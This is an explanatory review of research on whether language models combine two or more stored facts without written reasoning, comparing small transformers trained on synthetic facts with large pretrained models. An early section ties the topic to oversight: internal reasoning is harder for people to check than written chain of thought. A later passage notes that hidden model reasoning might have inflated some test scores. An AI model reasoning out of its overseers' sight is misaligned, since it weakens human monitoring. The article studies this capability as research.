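# Do findings about fact composition in small transformers trained on synthetic facts hold for large pretrained language models?

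## What is latent composition, and how do researchers test it?

Latent composition is a language model's ability to answer a question that requires two or more stored facts without writing out any intermediate steps. For example, a model may have stored both that Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition" and who his mother is, yet fail to name the mother of the singer of "Superstition" when it must answer immediately.

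Some researchers study this ability by training small transformers from scratch on invented facts (the transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models). Others test large language models already trained on enormous amounts of ordinary text, such as books and web pages. The small transformers can learn to combine facts, but only under particular conditions, and it is unclear whether the same conditions apply to a model that is hundreds of times larger and trained on ordinary text.

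Whether models can combine facts without writing out the steps matters for overseeing and correcting them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) is concerned with oversight, because people can check the reasoning an AI system writes out more easily than its internal reasoning. If models could not combine even two facts internally, they would probably have to write out more complicated plans too. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) raises the problem of correcting models. A model that stores combined facts separately, instead of working them out, will keep repeating the old combinations after someone has corrected the basic fact.

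### A two-hop question, step by step

The "Superstition" question comes from Yang and colleagues and can be answered from two atomic facts. An atomic fact is a single stored relation between two entities. Here, the two facts are that the singer of "Superstition" is Stevie Wonder and that the mother of Stevie Wonder is Lula. Chaining them gives an inferred fact, that the mother of the singer of "Superstition" is Lula. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, who links the two atomic facts but is never named in the question. The first hop goes from the song to Stevie Wonder, and the second goes from Stevie Wonder to Lula.

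Longer chains work the same way. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asks for the state flower of the US state that was number X to join the union, where X is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and Nebraska's flower is the goldenrod. The question takes three hops and leaves two links unstated, the number 37 and Nebraska.

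A model that uses chain of thought writes intermediate reasoning before its answer, such as "The singer of 'Superstition' is Stevie Wonder. Stevie Wonder's mother is Lula." Without chain of thought, the first thing it writes has to be "Lula". Researchers usually get this by instruction; Balesni and colleagues tell the model to answer directly, with no other text before or after. This is harder with some commercial models. Greenblatt could not switch off reasoning in Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so he wrote the start of the model's reply himself and marked any response that still included reasoning as wrong. He says there is a small chance that some reasoning was hidden from him, which would make the scores too high. He also tried adding filler after the question, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, and found that it helps the strongest models. Answers given after filler still count as latent, because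 the filler contains nothing about the bridge entity.

### Why it is harder without writing

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. It sends these lists through a stack of layers. In the standard design, which *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) uses, each layer has an attention module that moves information between tokens, followed by a small network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), that works on each token separately. Earlier research suggests that the MLPs hold much of a model's factual knowledge. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one new token.

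Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, and each layer runs once. Balesni and colleagues point out that this can prevent a model from combining two facts. If the model stores the first fact in its 20th layer and the second in its 10th, it finds the bridge entity only after passing the layer that holds the second fact. Chain of thought removes this problem because once the model has written the bridge entity, such as "Stevie Wonder", the name is part of the input to the next forward pass. The model can then look up the second fact starting from the first layer.

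So a fact that serves sometimes as the first hop and sometimes as the second may need two copies, one in an early layer and one in a later layer. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, published by EleutherAI, measures how much two-hop material transformers of different sizes can learn. The results are consistent with the idea that a model must learn each fact twice to answer latently, but not to answer with chain of thought. Storage order cannot be the whole explanation, though. Balesni and colleagues point out that facts spread evenly across the layers would be in the right order about half the time. If order were the only obstacle, accuracy should therefore be around 50%, but in some of their tests it was no better than chance.

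A model learns facts during training, which adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine what each layer does. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to change how a model behaves, and researchers can use it to teach a model new facts.

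### The compositionality gap

A model may score low on two-hop questions because it doesn't know the facts, even if it can compose them. So when Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models in 2022, they also asked about each part separately. They defined the compositionality gap as the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it answers both parts correctly.

Take a made-up set of 100 two-hop questions, with these results:

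| | Two-hop answer right | Two-hop answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts right | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| At least one part wrong | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The model knows both parts of 80 questions but fails to combine them in 32, a gap of 40%. Its two-hop accuracy is 50%, but 18 of the 50 failures involve a missing fact, so they are not evidence about composition. Some definitions divide by all 100 questions instead, which gives 32%. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) word their definition that way in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, but they plot the gap as a share of the questions for which the model gets every hop right. That share is easier to compare across models, since knowing fewer facts does not by itself shrink it.

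The model answered the two questions in the lower left of the table correctly without knowing both parts, so it must have guessed or used a shortcut, such as a memorized link between the song and the mother. Shortcuts could also explain some of the 48 successes above, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three pretrained models with between one and two billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains. One of them, Qwen3-1.7B, answered all 40 single-hop questions correctly but only 12 of the 20 composed ones, again a gap of 40%. With a different phrasing of the composed questions, it answered 14 correctly and the gap fell to 30%. Twenty chains are too few to support firm conclusions from either number. The errors are still informative, because the models typically replied with the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when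 asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, as if they had stopped after the first hop.

Wording also matters for the single facts. *Composition Collapse* (2026) objects that the usual gap mixes two failures, because a model often counts as knowing a date even if it gives the right one under one phrasing and a wrong one under another. On this view, part of any published gap may reflect unreliable knowledge of the single facts rather than failed composition. The paper proposes checking that the model gives the same correct answer across paraphrases before testing whether it can combine the facts.

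### Three kinds of experiment

The most tightly controlled experiments train a small model from scratch on synthetic facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) generate a random network of entities and relations in which every entity has 20 atomic facts. They train an eight-layer transformer on all of the atomic facts and some of the inferred ones, then test it on held-out inferred facts. Because they wrote the whole training set, they know that it doesn't directly state the answer to any test question. They can also change one factor at a time, such as the ratio of inferred to atomic facts, and train again. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose a similar set-up because nobody can see what a large model's pretraining text contained.

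Such experiments don't show whether their invented worlds resemble language closely enough for their results to carry over. Karmim, Marti and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, come closer to natural language by training on synthetic English biographies, with five differently worded versions for each of 100,000 people. For people who had never appeared in a composed example, a model could answer 97% of single-fact questions but only about 1% of two-hop questions. This is a clear failure of composition, but Karmim and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether the finding extends to naturally occurring text. Ordinary documents often mention related facts together, which might have some of the same effect as the composed examples in the synthetic data.

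Small-model studies also differ in their training objective. Many train the model to predict only the answer at the end of each sentence, whereas language models learn to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, compared the two objectives on the same data. When trained only on the answers, one of their specially designed transformers answered nearly all of the hardest questions, those about entities that had never served as a bridge in training. When trained on every token, it answered at most 1% of them. The model should work out the bridge entity after reading "the mother of Ann's", but the next word is a relation, such as "birthplace", so training on every token teaches it to predict a relation at that point instead of the mother. A modified design learned under both objectives, but when trained on every token it later lost some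 of what it had learned.

Researchers can also fine-tune a large pretrained model on invented facts. Balesni and colleagues made up 693 chains of facts about fictional couples. In one chain, Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. For 450 chains, the training data included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the model could learn the task. For the other 243, it contained only the separate facts, each in 30 wordings, and the model was tested on the two-hop questions. Because the couples were invented, the model could not have seen the answers in pretraining, so consistent success could only come from composing the facts. The model is also realistic, since it has the knowledge and skills it gained in pretraining.

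The weak point of these tests is that the model learns the facts late, in small numbers and from question-and-answer pairs. Greenblatt thinks the results so far suggest that such facts behave differently from those learned in pretraining. On the other side, Balesni and colleagues note that when models learn "A is B", they often cannot answer "B is A", whether the facts are natural or injected, which suggests that models store both kinds in similar ways. They accept that their data may be unusual in another way, because each chain has two atomic facts and one inferred fact, and nobody knows how that compares with ordinary text.

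The remaining approach is to question a pretrained model about natural facts, without further training. Yang and colleagues built 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types from Wikidata, a public database of facts. This is the only one of the approaches that directly measures what large models do with what they learned in pretraining, but the researcher doesn't control the training data. The combined fact may have appeared in that data, and many developers have not released their pretraining corpus. Even a released corpus is hard to search in full. Greenblatt therefore asks for combinations that hardly anyone would write down, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year (1900 + the atomic number of technetium). He also chose question templates with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. A model is therefore unlikely to succeed by luck,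 but the test doesn't show why it succeeds, because an outside researcher cannot repeat the pretraining with twice as many worked combinations and see what changes.

### What it would mean for a result to transfer

The claim that small-model results hold for large models can mean at least three things. The first is that large models show the same behaviour, such as combining some kinds of facts and failing on others. The second is that the same numerical relationships hold. Wang and colleagues found that a small transformer learns composition faster when its training data contain more inferred facts per atomic fact, a ratio they call φ, so one can ask whether and how strongly φ affects large models. The third is that large models use the same internal mechanism. In Wang and colleagues' transformer, the lower layers found the bridge entity and the upper layers used it to look up the second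 fact.

Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others. In Allen-Zhu's work on model architecture, a neighbouring subject, small synthetic tests on models with under 100 million parameters predicted that an added component would improve transformers, and it did so in every comparison at 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. At 8 billion parameters, the component reduced the training text needed by about 30%, but the small tests had not predicted the size of this benefit. The improvement at larger scale is encouraging for small experiments in general, but it does not settle anything about stored facts, because Allen-Zhu's two-hop test supplies the facts in the prompt.

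Mechanism is harder to establish, since two models can reach the same correct answers in different ways. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined Llama 3 3B's internal representations on questions it had answered correctly. When the task was to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers, as expected if the model takes the hops in turn. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director. Because a model can represent something without using it, the more convincing test is to change the intermediate step and see whether the answer changes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California,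 its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

Even in small models, behaviour does not reliably show which mechanism a model uses. Some small models learn to compose by grokking, which means they generalize only long after fitting their training data. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that the expected two-stage process can form without grokking and that a grokked model does not necessarily use it, so grokking is not proof of that process. For large models, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether the hops follow the order of the layers. If they do not, the small-model account of the mechanism is wrong for large models, but its predictions about which questions those models can answer might still be right.

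## What did small transformers show, and what do they predict?

Small transformers can learn to combine two facts they have never seen together, but usually only long after they have memorized their training data. They also tend to fail when a question depends on facts that appeared in training only on their own. Most of the evidence comes from a random network of invented facts that Wang and colleagues built and several other groups have reused. Because the network is artificial, its facts are easy to count, and the counts explain much of the models' behavior.

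### Composition arrives late

The main network has 2,000 entities and 200 kinds of relation. Each entity has 20 atomic facts, which makes 40,000 in total. Wang and colleagues picked 5% of these facts, or 2,000, to appear in training only on their own. The other 38,000 could also be parts of inferred facts.

This split allows tests of both in-distribution and out-of-distribution composition. Suppose that Ann's spouse and Carl's brother are both Bob, who was born in Rome, and that training includes inferred facts about the employer of Ann's spouse and the birthplace of Carl's brother. Asking for the birthplace of Ann's spouse then tests in-distribution composition, because the combination is new but each of its two atomic facts was part of another inferred fact in training. Out-of-distribution composition uses at least one atomic fact that appeared in training only on its own. In Wang and colleagues'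 out-of-distribution test, both atomic facts were of this kind.

With 20 facts per entity, the network contains 2,000 × 20 × 20 = 800,000 possible two-hop combinations, of which about 722,000 use only the 38,000 in-distribution facts. In the main run, the ratio φ of inferred facts to in-distribution atomic facts was 7.2, so the training set held 7.2 × 38,000 = 273,600 inferred facts, or about 38% of the 722,000. Adding the 40,000 atomic facts gives 313,600 training facts.

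The model was an eight-layer transformer with the same design as GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. It received each fact as a short string of symbols, one for the starting entity and one for each relation, and had to predict the final entity. Each training step covered 512 facts. After about 14,000 steps, or 23 passes through the data, it got more than 99% of the training facts right. Until then, its accuracy on unseen in-distribution combinations had never exceeded 9.2%.

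Many training runs would end at this point because the model has almost nothing left to learn from its training set, but Wang and colleagues kept training on the same data. Accuracy on the unseen combinations kept rising and came close to 100% after about 50 times as many steps (roughly 700,000 steps, or 1,100 passes through the data). This delayed generalization is called grokking. The model had still not learned out-of-distribution composition by 2 million steps, when training ended.

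### What changes the speed

The delay depends strongly on φ. When Wang and colleagues raised φ to 18, the delay almost disappeared, and the model reached 96.7% accuracy on unseen in-distribution combinations before it had finished fitting the training data.

Each in-distribution fact leads to an entity with about 19 in-distribution facts of its own, so φ cannot go much above 19 in this network. At φ = 18, the model had already seen about 95% of the possible combinations in training, and it was tested only on the rest. Because every entity has 20 facts, φ and the share of combinations seen in training rise together, so we cannot tell from these experiments which of them matters. In ordinary text, the two could vary separately. A well-known city has very many facts, so a model could read many combinations involving it and still have seen only a tiny share of the possible ones.

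The amount of data mattered much less. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of entities with φ fixed at 9, the gap between fitting the training data and generalizing stayed about the same, measured in passes through the data. Larger models needed fewer training steps but followed the same pattern. Generalization was slower, but still occurred, when each entity had a two-part name whose parts were shared with other entities, as people share first names and surnames.

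Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, looked at individual questions instead of the average ratio. In their account, a model learns that "Ann's spouse" and "Carl's brother" are interchangeable by seeing both lead to the same answers in several contexts, such as birthplace and employer. They counted these shared contexts in the training data for each test question. Models could quickly learn questions with many shared contexts, but improved late on those with few, even over very long training. A model could therefore still be unable to use many rarely combined facts even when the average φ is high.

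Chang and colleagues also measured how many training examples a model needs before it can answer all in-distribution questions. This number grew as roughly the 2.26th power of the number of symbols, close to what they had derived mathematically, and the exponent stayed the same in models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. In their task, doubling the number of symbols quadruples the number of single lookups but multiplies the examples needed by about 4.8, so the examples needed per lookup rise by about 20%. This differs slightly from Wang and colleagues' finding that only the ratio matters. The difference may come from the design of the task, since Wang and colleagues held the number of facts per entity constant.

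### Why composition can replace memorization

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for why a model changes its method when it already gets the training data right. In this account, two circuits, or internal mechanisms, compete. One memorizes the training examples and forms quickly. The other generalizes and forms slowly, but it can produce equally confident answers with smaller parameters. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, so once both circuits exist, the model gradually shifts towards the one that generalizes.

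The theory also implies that the shift can reverse. A network can memorize a very small dataset efficiently, so a network that has grokked should return to memorizing if training continues on too few examples. Varma and colleagues tested this and found that test accuracy collapsed.

Wang and colleagues applied the idea to facts by counting how many each method has to store. A model that memorizes must store every atomic fact and every inferred fact. A model that composes must store every atomic fact once and, in its upper layers, a second copy of each fact that serves as a second hop. In their network that is at most 40,000 + 38,000 = 78,000 facts, however many combinations the training set contains.

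| φ | Inferred facts in training | Share of possible combinations | Facts stored by memorizing | Facts stored by composing (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 205,200 | 28% | 245,200 | 78,000 |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 38% | 313,600 | 78,000 |
| 9.0 | 342,000 | 47% | 382,000 | 78,000 |
| 18.0 | 684,000 | 95% | 724,000 | 78,000 |

At φ = 7.2, memorizing takes about four times as much storage as composing, and at φ = 18 about nine times. This fits the finding that a higher φ speeds up the change from memorizing to composing. It also accounts for the weak effect of dataset size, because doubling the number of entities doubles both storage requirements and leaves their ratio unchanged. Varma and colleagues proposed a critical dataset size above which models generalize rather than memorize. Wang and colleagues argue that, for facts, the mix of atomic and inferred facts is critical instead. They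 also confirmed that stronger weight decay speeds up grokking, as the explanation predicts.

The count is only a rough guide because it weights every fact equally and leaves out the rest of the mechanism. It shows which method is more efficient, but not how long training will take to find it.

### Why some facts are missing from the upper layers

The same count explains the out-of-distribution failure. In Wang and colleagues' eight-layer model, the first hop ended and the second began at about the fifth layer. Early in training, changing the model's representation of the bridge entity had little effect on the answer. The effect grew much larger during grokking, which suggests that the late improvement came mainly from the model learning the second hop.

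A fact that appears only on its own in training is never used in that second lookup. The model can answer the single-fact question from its lower layers, so training doesn't put a copy of the fact in the upper ones. When a test question later needs the fact as a second hop, the only copy is in the lower layers, too early for the second lookup.

Two further experiments support this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of model to compare two entities, for example by age. The model can look up both ages at once in the same layers, and here it did generalize to facts that never appeared in a comparison during training. They also made the upper and lower halves of a transformer share parameters, so any fact in one half was available in the other. Out-of-distribution composition then emerged, though much later than in-distribution composition.

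*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for a transformer with a four-layer block that runs several times in each forward pass. When the block ran twice, the model could compose facts out of distribution after about 7,000 epochs. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does the same amount of computation, recovered the bridge entity but failed at the second hop. These results suggest that the obstacle is where the facts are stored. Standard language models may not have the same success, because their layers do not share parameters.

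### Which hop fails

Wang and colleagues' out-of-distribution questions used isolated facts for both hops, so it was unclear which hop caused the zero accuracy. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used the same design, again with 38,000 in-distribution facts, 2,000 isolated facts and 273,600 training combinations, but separately tested each arrangement of in-distribution and isolated facts across the two hops.

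Their model learned in three stages. It memorized the training data, then generalized to unseen in-distribution combinations. Much later, it began to answer questions with an isolated fact as the first hop and an in-distribution fact as the second. It kept failing questions with an isolated fact as the second hop. In a three-hop version, the model could again use isolated facts only as the first hop.

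In a more direct test, Ye and colleagues took some in-distribution facts and removed every training combination that used them as a second hop, but kept those that used them as a first hop. The model then failed on unseen questions that needed those facts as second hops, while its other answers were unaffected. Showing the model the facts on their own as well did not help. With the ordinary training set, the model learned to use a fact as a second hop sooner if the fact appeared more often in that role.

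Ye and colleagues attribute the success of the first hop to the order of the symbols. Their format resembles "Ann's spouse's birthplace", which begins the same way as the single-fact question "Ann's spouse". Because a transformer processes text from left to right, its internal state after "spouse" is identical in both cases, so what it learns from the single fact also applies to the first hop. The second hop doesn't have this advantage. English often puts the second relation first, as in "the birthplace of Ann's spouse", so the first hop's advantage may not fully extend to ordinary questions.

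The first-hop result also depends on the mix of facts. It appeared when 80% or more of the atomic facts were in-distribution, but not at 50% or 30%. The models in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, which had at most 15 million parameters, failed whenever training had left a fact out of either hop position. The reason for the disagreement is unclear. Models failed on the second hop in both studies, so that result is the safer basis for a prediction.

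*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* taught 2,000 new atomic facts to models that could already compose. The models could soon use the new facts as first hops but not as second hops, even though these transformers had shared parameters. Karmim and colleagues tried nine ways of adding composed examples to their synthetic biographies. The best raised two-hop accuracy to 76% for people who appeared in such examples during pretraining, but none helped the people who did not. This test does not show which hop failed, because those people's friends and enemies were also held out of the composed examples.

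In one important exception, *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) got an ordinary GPT-2-style model to compose isolated facts without showing it any combination that contained them. The training data presented each atomic fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder in front, which moved the fact to the position that a second hop occupies in a two-hop question. On a small network of 200 entities, the model eventually answered all the out-of-distribution questions. It failed if only the isolated facts appeared in the new format or if training included no combinations. The model apparently needed to see in-distribution facts both in the new format and in combinations to connect the format with composition.

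The same method only partly succeeded on a network as large as Wang and colleagues' full-size one within the same number of steps. Even so, the finding means that a fact can become usable as a second hop without appearing in a combination. This could matter a good deal for large models, because ordinary text mentions a fact at many places in a sentence and after many different words. Venuto and Venuto doubt that their exact format would carry over.

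### Five predictions for large models

Ye and colleagues caution that large models have far richer knowledge and probably combine it differently, so they call their findings "preliminary guidance rather than a complete explanation". They trained one larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on their synthetic data. It reached all three stages, but its performance in the last one fluctuated widely. They also argue that their high φ is realistic because text probably contains more combined facts than isolated ones. They give no measurement to support this, and the predictions below depend on it in several places.

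The prediction about training length is that in-distribution composition keeps improving long after a model has memorized the facts. Researchers can test this by comparing saved copies of one model from different points in pretraining, using only facts that the earliest copy has already memorized. If two-hop accuracy on those facts keeps rising, that would support the prediction. Composition that appeared as soon as the facts did and then stayed flat, well below perfect accuracy, would count against it.

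Neither outcome would be conclusive alone. The small models were trained repeatedly on the same data, whereas a large model continues to receive new text, so a late gain could come from new combinations instead of longer training on old ones. The small models also showed no delay when φ was high. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* similarly reports that its model learned to compose the isolated facts within 300,000 steps, instead of about a million, when training included combinations for them in both positions. The absence of a delay is therefore strong counterevidence only if the facts in question rarely appear in combinations.

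The ratio prediction is that a model learns composition faster when its training data contain more inferred facts per atomic fact. The cleanest test would be to train two otherwise identical large models on text with different values of this ratio, φ. With an existing model, researchers can compare facts that the model knows equally well but that appear in combinations at different rates in its training data. If the model is better at using the often-combined facts in new combinations, that supports the prediction. If the difference disappears after controlling for how well the model knows each fact, that counts against it. This control is essential because famous entities appear more often in every kind of sentence. Chang and colleagues' results suggest measuring the ratio separately for each fact, since an average over the whole corpus is a poor guide to rare ones.

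The second-hop prediction is the strictest of the five because it rules out using a fact as a second hop if the fact was never used that way in training. Evidence for it would be a large model that knows such a fact and can use it as a first hop, but consistently fails to use it as a second. Consistent success would be evidence against it, provided the model could not have guessed the answer or memorized it directly. Invented facts suit this test better than natural ones, whose combinations may have appeared in pretraining.

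Venuto and Venuto's exception affects how to interpret a success. If a large model can use a fact as a second hop after the fact has appeared in many positions and wordings, but never in a combination, the prediction is wrong as stated. The explanation behind it could still be right, because the varied text may have placed a copy of the fact in the upper layers. If the model can do this with a fact that has appeared in only one fixed form, that is evidence against both the prediction and the explanation.

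The depth prediction is that each additional hop in a chain of facts should require more layers and far more training examples. The main evidence comes from *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025), in which small models needed about 10 times as many training questions for three hops as for two, and about 100 times as many for four. In large models, it would support the prediction if deeper models could handle more hops than shallower ones with the same number of parameters and the same training.

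Errors accumulate with each hop even without a limit on depth, so a fall in accuracy alone would not support the prediction. A model that gets each hop right 90% of the time, independently, would correctly answer 81% of two-hop questions and 73% of three-hop questions. A model that handled longer chains about as well as this calculation suggests, without extra layers or training, would be evidence against the prediction. However, large models have many more than eight layers, so a limit might show only on chains longer than two or three hops.

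The layer-order prediction is that the model resolves the first hop in lower layers and the second in higher ones. Finding the bridge entity in the middle layers is weak support for this, because Ye and colleagues could read it from their model's internal state in 92% of cases at a stage when the model could not yet compose anything. Failing to find it is weak evidence against the prediction, since *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* could not reliably recover it even from models that behaved as if they performed two separate lookups.

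A better test is to swap the bridge entity's representation for another entity's, as in Anthropic's Texas and California experiment, but at different depths. A swap in the middle layers should change the answer, while the same swap near the top, after the second lookup, should not. The prediction would be wrong for questions that the model still answers correctly without the bridge entity's representation, or for which it completes the second lookup in lower layers than the first.

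## How well do large models combine facts learned in pretraining?

Large models can combine some of the facts they learned in pretraining without writing out the steps, but much less reliably than they recall the same facts individually. In tests from January 2026, the best model correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions. A newer model handled longer chains in an informal test that September. These scores are hard to compare with the small-model results because a right answer doesn't always mean that the model composed facts, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how often the training text combined the same facts.

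### Right answers without composition

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) discusses a test question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. To compose the answer, a model has to recall that Johansson was born in 1984 and then that the 1984 Games took place in the United States. But it could also answer correctly without using either fact. Johansson is American, so her name often appears near "United States" in ordinary text, and the model may have learned to link the two. Or it may ignore Johansson and guess the United States because that country has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other.

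To prevent the first kind of shortcut, Yang and colleagues left out every question whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. They also removed questions that a model might answer by guessing or by matching only part of the question. The remaining questions make up the SOCRATES dataset.

This filter can't be perfect, because two names that never appear together in any text researchers can search may still appear together in a company's private data. The filter also makes the test less typical of everyday use, because it removes pairs that people often mention together, which are probably the pairs users ask about most. A model could therefore do badly on SOCRATES and still answer many ordinary two-hop questions from memory.

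The study's main measure is latent composability, the share of two-hop questions a model answers correctly out of those where it knows both single facts. This equals 100% minus the compositionality gap, so a composability of 80% means a gap of 20%.

The paper first appeared in November 2024, when GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were among the best models available. Its results varied widely with the type of bridge entity. The best models reached a composability of about 80% when the bridge was a country, but only 5% when it was a year, as in the Johansson question. Models did far better when they could write out their reasoning.

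With differences this large, an overall average depends more on the choice of questions than on the model. Suppose a model scores 80% on questions whose bridge is a country and 5% on questions whose bridge is a year. Its average would be 72.5% if nine in ten questions used a country, but 12.5% if nine in ten used a year.

The small-model results suggest one reason why countries might be easier. People often write about the capital, language or president of a country they have introduced through a person or a city, so many facts about countries have probably served as second hops in training. Facts about years probably play this role less often. But countries and years also differ in other ways. A model can often tell someone's country from their name alone, so it may not need to recall a specific fact for the first hop. A year has to be exactly right, since the year before or after leads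 to a different Olympics or none at all. Yang and colleagues also found that models more often form an internal representation of the bridge entity for the kinds of question they answer well. This is evidence that models compose facts on those questions, but it doesn't explain why some bridges are easier to find than others.

### Chains that hardly anyone would write down

Greenblatt's January 2026 test avoids shortcuts in a different way, by joining unrelated facts. Most of his chains start with a question whose answer is a whole number. The number might be an element's atomic number, the age at which a famous person died, the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives, or the answer to a trivia question. The next link uses that number to identify something else, such as the state that joined the union in that position, the element with that atomic number, or the person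 who won a particular Nobel Prize or Oscar in the year 1900 plus the number. Many chains then continue to another fact, such as the state's motto or the day of the month on which the prizewinner was born. That day is also a number, so it can start another link. One four-hop question starts with the atomic number of magnesium, then goes to a winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature, the winner's day of birth, and the element with that atomic number.

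Greenblatt applied his 5% limit on lucky guessing to both intermediate and final answers. He also avoided descriptions that work almost like names. Writers so often introduce Andrew Johnson as "the 17th US president" that a model can probably recognize him immediately. A question about the 17th president's birthday is therefore closer to one hop than two.

To check whether the models failed because they didn't know the facts, Greenblatt asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 about each hop separately, and it got 99.7% right. It also answered 96.8% of the full questions correctly when it could reason in writing. Almost all of its failures without written reasoning must therefore come from combining the facts. The same may not be true of older models. GPT-4 probably knows fewer of the facts, and his scores include questions for which the model doesn't know every hop.

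| Model and release date | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, best reported | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, best reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | not given | 9.7% | not given | 3.9% |

The best scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 come from tests with filler. GPT-4's scores are the best it got with filler, a repeated question, or neither. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

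Many of these chains run through a year, which was the hardest kind of bridge entity for the 2024 models. The two studies use different questions and measures, but Gemini 3 Pro's 60% suggests a real improvement and not just an easier test. However, Opus 4.5 recalled almost all of the single facts and still scored lower than Opus 4, which came out half a year earlier.

The four-hop result is lower than Gemini 3 Pro's other scores would suggest. If the model completed each link between two facts 60% of the time, it would answer 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of three-hop questions, close to the actual 34%. It would also answer about 22% of four-hop questions, well above chance. This calculation is rough because the mix of facts changes with the number of hops, but it suggests that the longest chains fail for some reason besides errors accumulating across links.

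Success varied even among questions of the same form. Gemini 3 Pro correctly named the flower of the Nth state to join the union when N was Pushkin's age at death, but not when N was the atomic number of nickel or arsenic. Greenblatt compared ten of its successes on three-hop questions with ten of its failures and saw no strong pattern.

Gemini's scores are only reliable if he succeeded in stopping the model from reasoning before it answered. He thinks there is a bit less than a 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated them. He limited each response to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and removing the limit made no substantial difference. The model also scored near chance on four-hop questions, which it probably could have answered with hidden reasoning. The unusual set-up could also have lowered its scores, because the model had to continue a reply that someone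 else had started.

### What makes composition easier

Adding filler nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions and Opus 4's on two-hop questions. Repeating the question several times worked about as well. For the models other than Gemini, accuracy on two-hop questions rose smoothly as Greenblatt added more filler or repeats.

Filler gives a model more computation, because the model processes each extra token through all of its layers and can attend to the question each time. But filler does not add layers to an ordinary transformer, so it cannot help if the model has stored the second fact in too early a layer. The large gains therefore suggest that many failures without filler had a different cause. Repeating the question may help further, because a model processes text from left to right and has the whole question available when it processes the second copy.

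Accuracy also depended on which facts the models had to combine. When Greenblatt wrote an easier set of two-hop questions about facts he expected to be more familiar, Opus 4's accuracy with filler rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. He thinks, with low confidence, that Gemini may be unusually good at recalling prizewinners, who were missing from the easier set. The fall could also be noise, since the worked examples in the prompt had changed. Because the easier set contained different kinds of questions, familiarity may not be the only reason Opus 4 improved.

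In another experiment, Greenblatt put the facts in the prompt. For each hop, he gave Opus 4.5 a table of every possible answer, such as a list of years and the physicists who won the Nobel Prize in each. When the prompt repeated the question and tables, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of four-hop questions. It only had to match entries from one table to the next, without recalling anything from training.

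Opus 4.5 can therefore follow a chain of at least three links within a forward pass, but it has difficulty when it must retrieve the linked facts from its own parameters. Wang and colleagues' explanation for small transformers would predict this difference, because a model can look up a fact in the prompt from many different layers but may have stored a learned fact only in a low one. Retrieving a fact from memory may also just be harder than finding it in a table, whichever layer holds it, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

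Greenblatt also asked models to add up the answers to several unrelated questions, such as the age at which Rosalind Franklin died and the number of crusades to the Holy Land. A model can look up these numbers at the same time, since none depends on another. This was easier for models than following a chain with the same number of facts, but by less than he had expected. Gemini 3 Pro got within 10 of the right total on 75% of questions with six numbers, even though the typical total was almost 300.

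Wang and colleagues' small transformer also did better at comparing facts, which it could look up in parallel, than at chaining them. Large models show a similar but much smaller difference, since they partly succeed at both adding and chaining.

### Leo Gao's forecast

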